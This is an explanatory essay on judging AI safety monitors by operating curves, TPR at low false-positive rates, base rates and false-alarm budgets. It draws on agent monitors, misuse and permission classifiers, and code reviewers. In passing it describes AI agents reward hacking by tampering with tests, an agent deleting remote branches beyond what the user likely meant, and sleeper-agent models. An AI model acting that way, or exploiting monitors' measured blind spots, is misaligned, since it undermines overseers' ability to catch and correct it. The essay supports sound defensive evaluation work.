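# Judging AI monitors by operating curves rather than counts of successful catches

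## What a count of catches leaves out

An AI monitor is a system that reads what an AI model, a user or a piece of code does and flags whatever looks harmful. Some monitors are small classifiers that sort text into two categories. Others are general language models instructed to look for harmful behavior. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test set for such monitors, describes this second approach as the most widely adopted. AI companies run monitors over their own agents, customers' conversations and new code, and they publish figures on how well the monitors work. Often the figure is a count of attacks stopped or bugs found. Such a count alone can't show whether a monitor is very good or useless.

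### What monitors do

An agent monitor reads the record of work done by an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands and editing files. The benchmark *RH-Detect* (2026) includes a simple monitor that is little more than a prompt. A language model is given the transcript and told to look for reward hacking, which means pursuing the score instead of the task, for instance by tampering with the tests that grade the work. It returns its reasoning and a number from 0 to 100, the estimated probability that the user would want a flag. Someone has to choose a threshold before that number can determine whether the transcript is flagged.

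A misuse classifier monitors a model's users. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that guards mainly against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system first screens every exchange with a classifier that uses the model's internal activations and takes very little compute. A stronger classifier then evaluates the question and answer together for any exchange the first one flags. In one month of traffic, the whole system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

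A permission classifier replaces the person who would otherwise approve an agent's commands one by one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked its coding agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local copies. The classifier is meant to stop that command before it runs. In August 2026, Anthropic extended this arrangement to most of the product's paid plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

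The automated code reviewer described in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* runs several agents that search a proposed change to a program for bugs in parallel, check their findings, rank them by severity and post comments on the change.

A false alarm can lead to a single retry or take up an expert's time, depending on what happens after a flag. When the permission classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and calls a person. A code reviewer's comment goes to an engineer, who decides whether to accept the change. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how flags on the company's own agents escalate from activation probes to a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally human responders.

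### The four counts

Positive cases are the ones that really are bad, and negative cases the ones that really are harmless, whatever the monitor made of them. (As in medicine, "positive" is not a compliment.) Every case a monitor reads then falls into one of four groups:

- a true positive (TP) is a bad case that the monitor flags;
- a false negative (FN) is a bad case that it misses;
- a false positive (FP) is a harmless case that it flags;
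- a true negative (TN) is a harmless case that it lets through.

Four ratios follow from these counts. The true-positive rate, TPR = TP / (TP + FN), is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags. It is also called recall or the catch rate, and the miss rate is 1 − TPR. The false-positive rate, FPR = FP / (FP + TN), is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of flagged cases that are bad. The base rate, (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN), is the share of all cases that are bad.

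Suppose three companies each announce that their monitor "caught 40 attacks". Each monitor read 1,000 cases from its own company's traffic.

| Monitor | TP | FN | FP | TN | TPR | FPR | Precision | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the cases and discriminates | 40 | 10 | 19 | 931 | 80% | 2% | 68% | 5% |
| Flags everything | 40 | 0 | 960 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 4% | 4% |
| Flags half of all cases at random | 40 | 40 | 460 | 460 | 50% | 50% | 8% | 8% |

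All three announcements are true. The monitor that flags everything has the best catch rate of the three, and it will have a perfect one on any traffic. A monitor that flags at random flags bad and harmless cases at the same rate, apart from luck, so its TPR equals its FPR and its precision equals the base rate. A monitor with skill has a higher TPR than FPR. A monitor that produces a score has a different pair of rates at each threshold, and these pairs make up its operating curve.

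Training can produce a monitor that comes close to flagging everything. Yang and colleagues built a test set of 1,505 bad responses, each with a harmless counterpart, and trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, as a monitor on different kinds of misbehaviour. After training on insecure code and similar violations, it missed none of the bad cases of that kind and flagged only 3% of the harmless ones, but it missed 86% of the cases in which a model had gamed a coding task. After training on sycophancy and bias, where a hint in the question steers the answer, it missed few bad cases in almost every category, but it also flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless responses, depending on the category. A count of catches leaves out these false alarms, so it would make the second monitor look like the better all-rounder.

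The same calculation works for code review. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude models each review 90 patches (small changes meant to fix a reported bug) at three levels of effort, for 810 reviews in all. Some of the authors work for a company that uses such a reviewer in its product. The reviewers rejected bad patches 205 times and accepted them 290 times, so the pooled TPR is 205 / 495, or 41%. Reporting only the 205 rejections would be accurate and sound impressive, but it would omit the 290 misses. The reviewers also rejected correct patches in 27 of 315 reviews, an FPR of about 9%.

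Precision in that experiment was 205 / 232, or 88%, but the authors had chosen the sample so that well over half the patches were bad. Among patches of this type that pass the benchmark's ordinary tests, they put the share of bad ones at about 17%. At that base rate, the same TPR and FPR would give a precision of roughly 49%. Precision therefore depends on the cases a monitor reads as well as on the monitor itself, and it falls as bad cases become rarer.

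Someone also has to establish which cases are bad, which is seldom straightforward. Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 of their labels against written rules and changed 11. Eight patches went from wrong to correct, mostly because the failing test required a detail that was missing from the bug report. Harmless cases need checking too. The evaluation group METR (2025) published 10,919 agent transcripts for testing monitors. Staff had confirmed by hand that 1,014 of them were benign, and presumed the same of another 8,229 in which they had neither found nor induced bad behaviour. METR expects about 6% of the presumed labels to be wrong, which would be about 490 transcripts. A monitor that correctly flags one of these would be scored as raising a false alarm.

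These rates also can't be compared directly because they are based on different units. METR's unit is a whole run, the permission classifier's is a single action, and a code reviewer's may be a patch, a bug or a comment.

### Three omissions

Catch claims tend to go wrong in three ways, and a claim can manage all three at once.

**A count of catches doesn't include the total number of bad cases.** Suppose a company reports that its monitor stopped 312 data thefts last quarter. If there were 320 attempts, the monitor stopped nearly all of them, but if there were 30,000, it stopped about 1%. The count will also rise if attackers get busier or the company gains customers, even if the monitor stays the same.

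A falling count is just as hard to interpret. In a September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks. The newer model most likely misbehaved less. But the count would also have fallen by half if both models had misbehaved equally often and the monitor had caught half as large a share of the newer model's misbehaviour. Distinguishing these explanations requires the monitor's true positive rate on each model.

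Even when a claim gives a total, it can be unclear which cases the total includes. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested five language models as screens for dangerous genetic designs, using harmless stand-ins for toxins as the positive cases. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 11 of the 29 stand-ins on which it gave a verdict, a TPR of 38%. Cases where a model declined to engage or returned an error counted as neither catches nor misses. Two of the other models gave verdicts on 100 stand-ins each, and with that total, 11 catches would be a TPR of 11%. Excluding refusals is defensible because a refusal produces no verdict, but readers need to know about the exclusion.

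**A count of catches leaves out how many harmless cases the monitor flagged.** The claim "our monitor catches 98% of malicious commands" gives a true positive rate (TPR), which is better than a bare count, but a monitor that flags everything would score 100%. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) tests a detector for web requests that reach data the sender has no right to see. The detector caught 100% of these requests in the paper's benchmark, but it also flagged 33.65% of legitimate ones. The paper reports both figures and an F1-score (a kind of average of precision and recall) of 56.63%, which implies that only about two in five alerts were genuine. A simpler rule in the same test, based on a list of permitted accesses, caught less and raised fewer false alarms. The detection rate alone can't show which is preferable,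 because that depends on how burdensome false alarms are.

The FPR of a code reviewer can't be calculated directly, because nobody can list every false alarm the reviewer could have raised but didn't. Vendors therefore usually report precision instead. In a May 2026 test by the vendor Tenki, Elsayed reported that the company's reviewer had found 84 of 122 known bugs, while the next two tools had found 44 each. Its precision was 0.30, which implies about 280 findings, nearly 200 of them counted as wrong under the benchmark. Elsayed acknowledges that the tool catches more because it comments more. Without the precision figure, readers could mistake the gap between 84 and 44 for a simple difference in skill.

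A count of catches can be misleading when the monitor selected the cases. Suppose a team reports that its monitor flagged all 500 incidents reviewed from its alert queue. Only flagged incidents enter that queue, so the result was guaranteed. Few real claims are this obviously flawed, but weaker versions are common. Anthropic's account of its code reviewer reports that engineers marked less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. That is some evidence of high precision, though findings that nobody marked also count in the reviewer's favour. It is no evidence about the bugs the reviewer missed, because the sample includes only the reviewer's own findings.

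The labels can introduce the same fault. If researchers recheck only the cases where the monitor disagrees with the label, every correction will favour the monitor, and the cases where both are wrong will go uncorrected. Shen and colleagues rechecked every label for this reason.

Test cases are better drawn from a source independent of the monitor. For the permission classifier, Anthropic gathered 52 dangerous actions from real sessions that an employee had refused or that were flagged afterwards. It reported that the classifier let 17% of them through and, on a separate set of 10,000 ordinary actions, raised false alarms on 0.4%. The sample of dangerous actions is small and could not include any whose danger went unnoticed, but it does provide an estimate of how often the classifier misses dangerous actions.

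### When a bare count is enough

A single confirmed catch is still useful evidence because it proves that the monitor can flag a case of that kind, which matters if people had doubted it. Anthropic describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine but would have broken the service's login system. The automated reviewer marked it as critical, and the engineer later admitted that they would have missed it. This is good evidence that an automated reviewer can find a bug that a competent person overlooks, and adding a denominator would not strengthen it.

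A catch is better evidence of ability when the reviewer identifies the fault, because a flag without a reason may be luck. In the *BioFirewall* test, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged one of 100 toxin stand-ins and one of 100 harmless designs. Random flagging would give about the same result, so the single catch is no evidence of ability. Shen and colleagues had language models check the 205 rejections of bad patches and found that most named the defect that the test checks, so the reviewers were mostly rejecting those patches for relevant reasons.

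Confirmed catches also put a floor under the number of bad cases: after 40 real attacks, there were at least 40. That can justify an investigation, a change of passwords or a pause, and nobody should wait for an FPR before looking into a confirmed data theft. The trouble starts when someone takes the count as a measure of how safe the monitor makes a system, or as a reason to buy one monitor over another. Then the following questions need answers:

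- How many bad cases were there, and how does the claimant know?
- How many harmless cases did the monitor read, and how many of them did it flag?
- Where did the cases come from, and did the monitor's own flags help to choose them?
- Who decided which cases were bad, and had they seen the monitor's verdict first?
- Is a "case" an action, a conversation, a patch or a comment, and what became of the cases without a verdict?
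- How common are bad cases where the monitor will run, compared with the test?
- How many would a keyword list have caught, or a coin, with the same number of false alarms?

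## The operating curve and what a single score hides

The operating curve plots TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. It is usually called the ROC curve, for "receiver operating characteristic". According to the University of Virginia Library's *ROC Curves and AUC for Models Used for Binary Classification*, the name dates from the Second World War, when such graphs showed how well radio operators could tell real radar signals from noise.

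### Drawing a curve from ten cases

Suppose a monitor gives each of ten transcripts, five bad and five harmless, a score from 0 to 100. With the threshold above every score, the monitor flags nothing. As the threshold drops past one transcript at a time, each bad transcript raises the TPR by a fifth and moves the curve up, while each harmless one raises the FPR by a fifth and moves the curve right.

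| Score just passed | Transcript | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 0% | 0% |
| 95 | bad | 20% | 0% |
| 90 | bad | 40% | 0% |
| 80 | harmless | 40% | 20% |
| 75 | bad | 60% | 20% |
| 60 | bad | 80% | 20% |
| 55 | harmless | 80% | 40% |
| 40 | harmless | 80% | 60% |
| 30 | bad | 100% | 60% |
| 20 | harmless | 100% | 80% |
| 5 | harmless | 100% | 100% |

The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them all would leave it unchanged. It also doesn't depend on the base rate, so adding fifty more harmless transcripts of the same kind would lower the precision but, apart from chance variation, wouldn't move the curve.

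People usually join the points with straight lines. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, justify this by choosing between thresholds at random. A threshold of 85 gives a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 0%, and a threshold of 58 gives a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%. Tossing a coin for each transcript to decide which threshold applies gives, on average, a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10%. This is better than a threshold of 78, which has a lower TPR (40%) and a higher FPR (20%).

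A monitor that gives every case the same score can flag only everything or nothing. These two options are the ends of the diagonal, where TPR equals FPR, and flagging at random can reach any point on it. A monitor whose curve is well below the diagonal still provides information, because reversing its verdicts would put the curve above the diagonal.

If one monitor's curve lies above another's at every FPR, it dominates and is the better choice whichever FPR is used. Often the curves cross. The University of Virginia Library gives an example of two models whose curves have the same area under them. At an FPR of 10%, the first model catches 70% of positive cases and the second catches 35%. At an FPR of 70%, the first catches 80% and the second 90%, so which model is better depends on which errors its users can tolerate.

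### The best possible curve

Choosing a threshold is a form of hypothesis testing. *ROC Curve and Precision-Recall* (Salmon, 2026) explains this with a medical test in which each patient is presumed healthy until the evidence is strong enough. A false alarm is a Type I error, and a miss is a Type II error. The Neyman-Pearson lemma identifies the best test of this kind.

Let p₁(x) be the probability of seeing a case x among bad cases, and p₀(x) its probability among harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is

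Λ(x) = p₁(x) / p₀(x).

The lemma states that, among all rules with an FPR of at most α, none has a higher TPR than the rule "flag x if Λ(x) > c", with c set so that the FPR is exactly α. (If many cases tie at Λ(x) = c, the rule flags some of them at random to reach α.)

The proof is short. Wherever the likelihood-ratio rule flags a case and a rival rule doesn't, p₁ is at least c × p₀. Wherever only the rival flags a case, p₁ is at most c × p₀. Adding up all the disagreements gives

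TPR(best) − TPR(rival) ≥ c × [FPR(best) − FPR(rival)] ≥ 0,

because the best rule uses the whole allowance α and the rival can't exceed it.

Suppose one command appears in 2% of bad transcripts and 0.01% of harmless ones, while another appears in 60% of bad transcripts and 20% of harmless ones. The second command is more common in bad transcripts, but its likelihood ratio is only 3, compared with 200 for the first. Flagging every transcript that contains the second command would produce an FPR of 20% when the cap might be 1%, so a monitor under a tight cap should flag the rarer command first.

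A monitor doesn't have to calculate Λ to achieve this, as long as it ranks cases in the same order as Λ does. A correct estimate of the probability that each case is bad, given everything in it, would produce that ranking at any base rate. In practice, nobody knows p₀ and p₁ for agent transcripts. The lemma also applies only to a particular mix of bad cases. If a new kind of misbehaviour appears, p₁ changes, and the old rule may no longer be the best.

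### One number for the whole curve

AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0.5 for the diagonal. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. The ten transcripts above make 25 such pairs. The bad transcripts with scores of 95 and 90 each outscore all five harmless ones, those with 75 and 60 each outscore four, and the one with 30 outscores two. The bad transcript therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80.

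Two very different monitors can have the same AUROC. Suppose monitor A has the curve TPR = 0.4 + 0.6 × FPR, and monitor B has TPR = FPR / 0.6 until TPR reaches 100%. Both have an AUROC of 0.70.

| FPR | A catches | B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 40.6% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 43.0% | 8.3% |
| 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 60% | 76.0% | 100% |

Monitor A scores 40% of the bad cases above every harmless case but can't distinguish the other bad cases from harmless ones. Monitor B scores 40% of the harmless cases below every bad case but can't distinguish the other harmless cases from bad ones. In traffic with 100,000 harmless cases and 100 bad ones, a false positive rate of 1% means 1,000 false alarms. At that rate, A catches about 41 bad cases and B about two. B could still clear 40% of the harmless traffic without missing a bad case and leave the rest to a better monitor.

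Gneiting and Vogel suggest verbal labels for AUROC values, and theirs for 0.70 is "moderate". It would apply equally to A and B.

Two monitors can have the same high AUROC and still perform very differently at low FPRs. A monitor of A's type with the curve TPR = 0.98 + 0.02 × FPR has an AUROC of 0.99, and so does one of B's type with TPR = FPR / 0.02 until TPR reaches 1. At an FPR of 0.1%, the first catches 98% of the bad cases and the second catches 5%. FPRs between 0 and 1% take up a hundredth of the graph's width, so performance there can change AUROC by at most 0.01.

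### The precedent from privacy research

Privacy researchers met this problem some years earlier. A membership inference attack is a method for inferring whether a particular example was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) objected that the field judged such attacks by averages. They compared two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy.

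The same fault appeared in a real attack, which guesses that an example was in the training data if the model's error on it is low. Carlini and colleagues tried it on an image classifier, using 25,000 training images and 25,000 that the model had never seen. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images it was most confident were training data. It did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%, and at 0.1% it identified none of the training images. It was good at recognising images that were *not* in the training data.

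Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the whole curve with logarithmic scales on both axes. These scales make the range from 0.01% to 0.1% as wide as the range from 10% to 100%, so differences at low FPRs become visible. They also built an attack that approximates the likelihood ratio by training many models with and without the example in question, fitting a bell curve to the errors in each group, and checking which group the target model resembles more. At low FPRs, this attack succeeded ten times as often as earlier ones.

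Later papers have adopted the recommendation, though not uniformly. *LeakBoost* (2026), which presents another such attack, uses TPR at low FPR as a main measure and AUROC as a supplemental one. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) reports TPR at 1% FPR alongside AUROC and plain accuracy.

The LessWrong post *PSA* asked AI safety researchers to follow the same example. Its author, who had worked on privacy, had read an Anthropic post about classifiers that detect sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger. The AUROCs were all between 97% and 99%, too close together to show much. Anthropic had helpfully enlarged the part of the graph below 5% FPR, but a reader with a new classifier still couldn't compare it with Anthropic's at 0.1% FPR. *PSA* proposed that anyone presenting a misalignment classifier report its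 TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and plot the curve on log-log axes. The Anthropic team agreed that the field could use better standard metrics, and posted both the log-log plot and a table of the requested TPRs, which it could produce from its existing scores.

The analogy with privacy has a limit. An attack that exposes one person in a thousand with certainty is a serious breach, but a monitor that catches one bad case in a thousand is close to worthless. Low FPRs matter for monitors because most of the cases they check are harmless, but a monitor also needs a high TPR at those low FPRs.

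### Other summaries

Partial AUROC measures the area under only part of the curve. The University of Virginia Library gives the example of a spam filter whose developer rules out any FPR above 2.5% and ignores the curve beyond it. Dividing partial AUROC by the width of the FPR range gives the average TPR within that range. Between 0 and 1% FPR, that average is 40.3% for monitor A and 0.8% for monitor B. Some sources report the area without dividing it, as the library does when it gives a partial area of 0.2 for FPRs up to 30%, where the maximum is 0.3 rather than 1.

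Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic used a logarithmic version in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, which tests ways of detecting requests for help with biological weapons that take little compute. They measured the area under the curve between FPRs of 0.1% and 10%, with FPR on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. They considered ordinary AUROC unreliable at low FPRs and the TPR at any single FPR too noisy. On this measure, scaled so that a perfect monitor gets 1, A would score 0.41 and B 0.04.

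F1 and the g-mean each describe a single threshold. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR. With π for the base rate, it comes to

F1 = 2π × TPR / [π × (1 + TPR) + (1 − π) × FPR].

The g-mean is √(TPR × (1 − FPR)), which doesn't contain π.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) uses the g-mean to measure how well a monitor can detect a model's behaviour from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The blog post *CoT monitorability* explains that they preferred it to F1 because F1 mixes how often a model misbehaves with how visible the misbehaviour is. Suppose a monitor has a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1% on every model it reads. Its F1 is 0.99 for a model that misbehaves 90% of the time and 0.66 for one that misbehaves 1% of the time. (The post prints 0.33, but its own formula gives 0.66.) The better-behaved model therefore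 looks harder to monitor, although the monitor detects its misbehaviour just as reliably. The g-mean is 0.99 for both. It is also 0 for a monitor that flags everything, whereas F1 would be 0.999 for that monitor if 99.9% of the cases were bad.

Later work mostly reports the square of the g-mean, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) calculates as TPR × (1 − FPR). When a test adds a hint to a question, nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused, so *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) calculates TPR using the change in how often the model gives the hinted answer. Suppose a model gives that answer 30% of the time without the hint and 80% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for at least 50 of those 80 points, or 62.5% of the hinted answers. If the monitor attributes half of the hinted answers to the hint,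 its TPR counts as 0.5 / 0.625, or 80%. This calculation sets a minimum standard but doesn't measure the actual catch rate, since a monitor could flag the wrong half and get the same figure. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applied the method with 30 responses to each prompt with the intervention and 30 without.

The g-mean suits comparisons between models, but it is a poor measure of whether a monitor is usable. *CoT monitorability* points out that a monitor that misses 36% of bad cases and raises no false alarms gets the same g-mean, 0.8, as one that misses 20% and has an FPR of 20%. The g-mean also barely reflects differences at low FPRs. If the FPR of a monitor with a TPR of 80% rises from 0.1% to 1%, it raises ten times as many false alarms, but its g-mean only falls from 0.894 to 0.890. If one case in a thousand is bad, the same change lowers its F1 from 0.57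 to 0.14. F1 depends on the base rate, which is a drawback when comparing models that misbehave at different rates but an advantage when judging a monitor for traffic whose base rate is known.

### The case for AUROC

AUROC has advantages. People who publish a monitor often don't know what threshold its users will need, and AUROC doesn't require them to choose one. Plain accuracy can make a good classifier look bad just because its threshold is poorly chosen, as *PSA* acknowledges. AUROC also doesn't depend on the base rate, and every test case contributes to it. A TPR at 0.1% FPR is much less stable. With 1,000 harmless test cases, that FPR allows one false alarm, so the result depends on the one or two highest-scoring harmless cases, and a single wrong label among them could change it.

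Ordinary AUROC is sometimes enough. *A Generalization of ROC AUC for Binary Classifiers* describes a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to build a classifier that catches descriptions of people being injured. The team was willing to discard a good deal of harmless text in order to catch nearly every injury. The post proposes a version of AUROC that can give more weight to chosen parts of the curve, but the team never tried it because the ordinary version was good enough.

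That project could tolerate a moderate FPR, but a monitor that reads millions of mostly harmless actions can't. More than half of its AUROC comes from FPRs above 50%, at which nobody would run it. Carlini and colleagues made the same observation about privacy attacks. The monitor's users also have to pick a threshold, and AUROC doesn't help them find one.

AUROC is also less comparable across papers than it seems, because it depends on which harmless cases the testers chose. Cunningham and colleagues included many harmless prompts that look dangerous, and expected a much higher FPR on them than on typical traffic. A better monitor could get a lower AUROC on such a test than a worse monitor gets on an easier one. A TPR at a fixed FPR has the same weakness. On a shared test set, AUROC ranks two monitors correctly if one curve dominates the other, but readers need the curves to check this. Testers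 can reasonably publish AUROC if they also publish the curve and a few TPRs at low FPRs.

### Straight lines in logit space

If operating curves followed a simple law, a few measured points would reveal the rest. Staley, Bhatt and Stastny, in Redwood Research's *Logit ROCs* (2026), propose such a law: a monitor's TPR is linear in its FPR when both are in logit space. The logit of a rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and falls without limit as p approaches 0. The proposal is then

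logit(TPR) = a + b × logit(FPR),

with two constants, a and b, for each monitor.

Signal detection theory, which studies how people and instruments tell signals from noise, has long made a similar change of scale using a function based on the normal distribution, as decidables' tutorial *zROC Space* explains. If the scores of bad and harmless cases each follow a bell curve, the operating curve becomes a straight line on that scale. The logit function has much the same shape as that function, so many monitors' operating curves could plausibly be roughly straight on a logit scale too.

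A law like this would save a lot of work, because measuring the TPR directly at an FPR of 0.01% would take at least tens of thousands of harmless cases. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of bad cases at an FPR of 10%, and 50% at 1%. The line through those points has a slope b of about 0.58. Extending it to lower FPRs gives a predicted TPR of 21% at an FPR of 0.1%, and 6% at 0.01%.

The extrapolation can be wrong because it depends on the highest-scoring harmless cases, which a small test set may not contain. If one harmless transcript in a thousand records an authorised security test, and the monitor scores all of these above any real attack, the TPR is zero at every FPR below 0.1%, whatever the line predicts. A test set with 500 harmless transcripts could easily include none of these security tests. The low-error attack in Carlini and colleagues' experiment is a real classifier that caught nothing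 at 0.1% FPR, whereas a straight line in logit space always predicts a TPR above zero.

The line can also underestimate the TPR. Monitor A catches just over 40% of bad cases however low the FPR goes, but a line through its points at 10% and 1% FPR would predict a TPR of 31% at 0.01% FPR.

The formula can make implausible predictions at the extremes. If b is greater than 1, it predicts a TPR below the FPR once the FPR is low enough, which is worse than flagging at random. The bell-curve model has a similar defect, and Gneiting and Vogel found that a more flexible family of curves fitted their medical and weather data better. A plot that looks straight is also weaker evidence than it appears, because TPR and FPR both rise as the threshold falls, so almost any monitor's points will correlate strongly, and because neighbouring points share most of their cases.

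A fitted line is a sensible way to smooth out noise within the range a team has measured. Below that range, the line is a prediction, which the team can check by running the monitor on more harmless cases.

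## False-positive budgets and how to keep to them

An operating curve shows which pairs of TPR and FPR a monitor can reach, but whoever runs the monitor still has to choose one. That choice depends on how many false alarms they can handle. When bad cases are rare, even a tiny FPR can produce far more false alarms than catches.

### Precision when bad cases are rare

Suppose a monitor reads N cases, and a share π of them are bad. It flags π × N × TPR bad cases and (1 − π) × N × FPR harmless ones. Precision is the bad share of everything it flags, so N cancels out:

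precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR].

If a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day and 10 of those sessions are bad, a monitor with a TPR of 90% will catch an average of nine bad sessions a day.

| FPR | Catches a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 9 | about 1 | 90% |

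An FPR of 1% would look respectable in most tests, but here reviewers would have to read about 1,000 harmless sessions to find nine bad ones. Catching all ten bad sessions at that FPR would only raise precision from 0.9% to 1.0%. The reason is clearer if we divide the catches by the false alarms:

catches / false alarms = [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR / FPR].

The first factor is 1/9,999 in this example, so TPR has to be about 10,000 times FPR before an alarm is as likely to be right as wrong. TPR can't go above 100%, so FPR can be at most about 0.01%.

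Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which followed a 1999 conference paper, makes this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a test. Axelsson's first example is a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

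Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with a few dozen users, which records 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. With a TPR of 70%, the same FPR would give a precision of 58%. At an FPR of 0.1%, there would be 100 false alarms a day, and precision would be about 2% even if every intrusion were caught. Axelsson expected that the installation's one security officer would then stop caring when the alarm went off.

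The evidence for that expectation was limited. Axelsson knew of no experiments on how people respond to false intrusion alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. The arithmetic holds regardless, but the lowest precision that reviewers will tolerate has to be measured, and it may differ for people whose whole job is to review alarms.

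A low base rate also makes a monitor's "all clear" seem more informative than it is. In the example above, a monitor that never flags anything would be right about 99.99% of the sessions it clears, and a company could truthfully advertise that figure for such a monitor.

### Where a budget comes from

A false-positive budget is the highest false-positive rate (FPR), or the largest number of false alarms, that the people affected by them will accept. If two reviewers can each check 50 alarms a day, a company with 100,000 harmless sessions a day can handle an FPR of about 0.1%, or slightly less because the reviewers must also check genuine alarms. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes a security team that screens 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. An FPR of 1% sends about 500 legitimate emails to analysts every day, and an FPR of 1.5% sends about 750. A test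 with equal numbers of legitimate and phishing emails would barely show this difference, even though it gives the analysts about 250 more emails to check each day.

False alarms reduce privacy as well as taking up reviewers' time. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI shows people only the internal interactions that appear problematic, which the company argues limits broader human review. With such a system, every false alarm means a person reads a harmless session that would otherwise have stayed private.

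When a monitor blocks requests automatically, its false positives stop users from doing legitimate things. An early version of Anthropic's misuse classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this limited the system's viability for deployment, and that its successor flags 0.05%. These are shares of all traffic, so they include any correct catches. The FPR can't be higher than the overall flag rate divided by 1 − π, where π is the share of cases that are bad. When bad cases are rare, this ceiling is only slightly above the flag rate, so an operator can put an upper limit on the FPR without labelling any cases.

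The successor's two stages also have different false-positive budgets. A false alarm at the first stage uses only some computing power, so that stage can have a much higher FPR than the whole system. A permission classifier for a coding agent can also have more false alarms, since most of them only cause a retry.

Researchers usually treat the budget as a constraint. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, look for the monitor and threshold that catch the most misuse while flagging less than 10% of harmless transcripts. A 10% budget is workable for comparing monitors in a laboratory, but for the company with 100,000 sessions a day, it would mean 10,000 false alarms daily.

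A limit on the number of false alarms may not be enough. Axelsson's officer might have had time to investigate 100 alarms a day, but not the patience if 98 of them were false. Operators may also need to set a minimum precision, which is harder to guarantee because precision depends on the base rate. If only one of the company's 100,000 daily sessions were bad instead of ten, precision at an FPR of 0.01% would fall from 47% to 8%, even though the same monitor would still raise about ten false alarms a day.

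### Per action or per task

An FPR is hard to interpret without its unit. Axelsson grouped log records into events of ten records each, so an FPR of 1 in 100,000 events meant one false alarm a day. The same FPR per record would have meant ten a day.

Agent monitors often check every step of a task. If each check has an FPR of p and the errors are independent, the chance that a harmless task gets through n checks without an alarm is (1 − p)^n. The FPR per task is therefore

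1 − (1 − p)^n.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that an FPR of 5% per check becomes 22.6% over five checks, 40.1% over ten, and 64.2% over twenty. Even at the 0.4% per action that Anthropic reported for its permission classifier, a session with 200 ordinary actions would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

In practice, false alarms are seldom independent. A folder with a suspicious name might trigger one every time the agent opens it, while most other tasks pass without any. If a monitor checks each task n times with an FPR of p per check, and independence isn't assumed, the FPR per task can be anywhere from p to n × p (or 100%, if that is lower). It equals p if the same tasks trigger an alarm at every check, and n × p if no task triggers more than one.

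A cautious operator can divide the budget by the number of checks. With a budget of 1% per session and 50 actions per session, this allows an FPR of 0.02% per action, which keeps the session within budget whether or not the errors are independent. However, such a low rate is hard to measure, and if errors cluster in a few sessions, the threshold will be stricter than it needs to be.

It is usually easier to score each session by its highest-scoring action and set the threshold on those session scores. This measures the FPR per session directly, including any clustering. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, flagging a model's whole output if any step crosses the threshold. They found that using one threshold for all steps was simple and effective, although the resulting monitor is only as good as its score.

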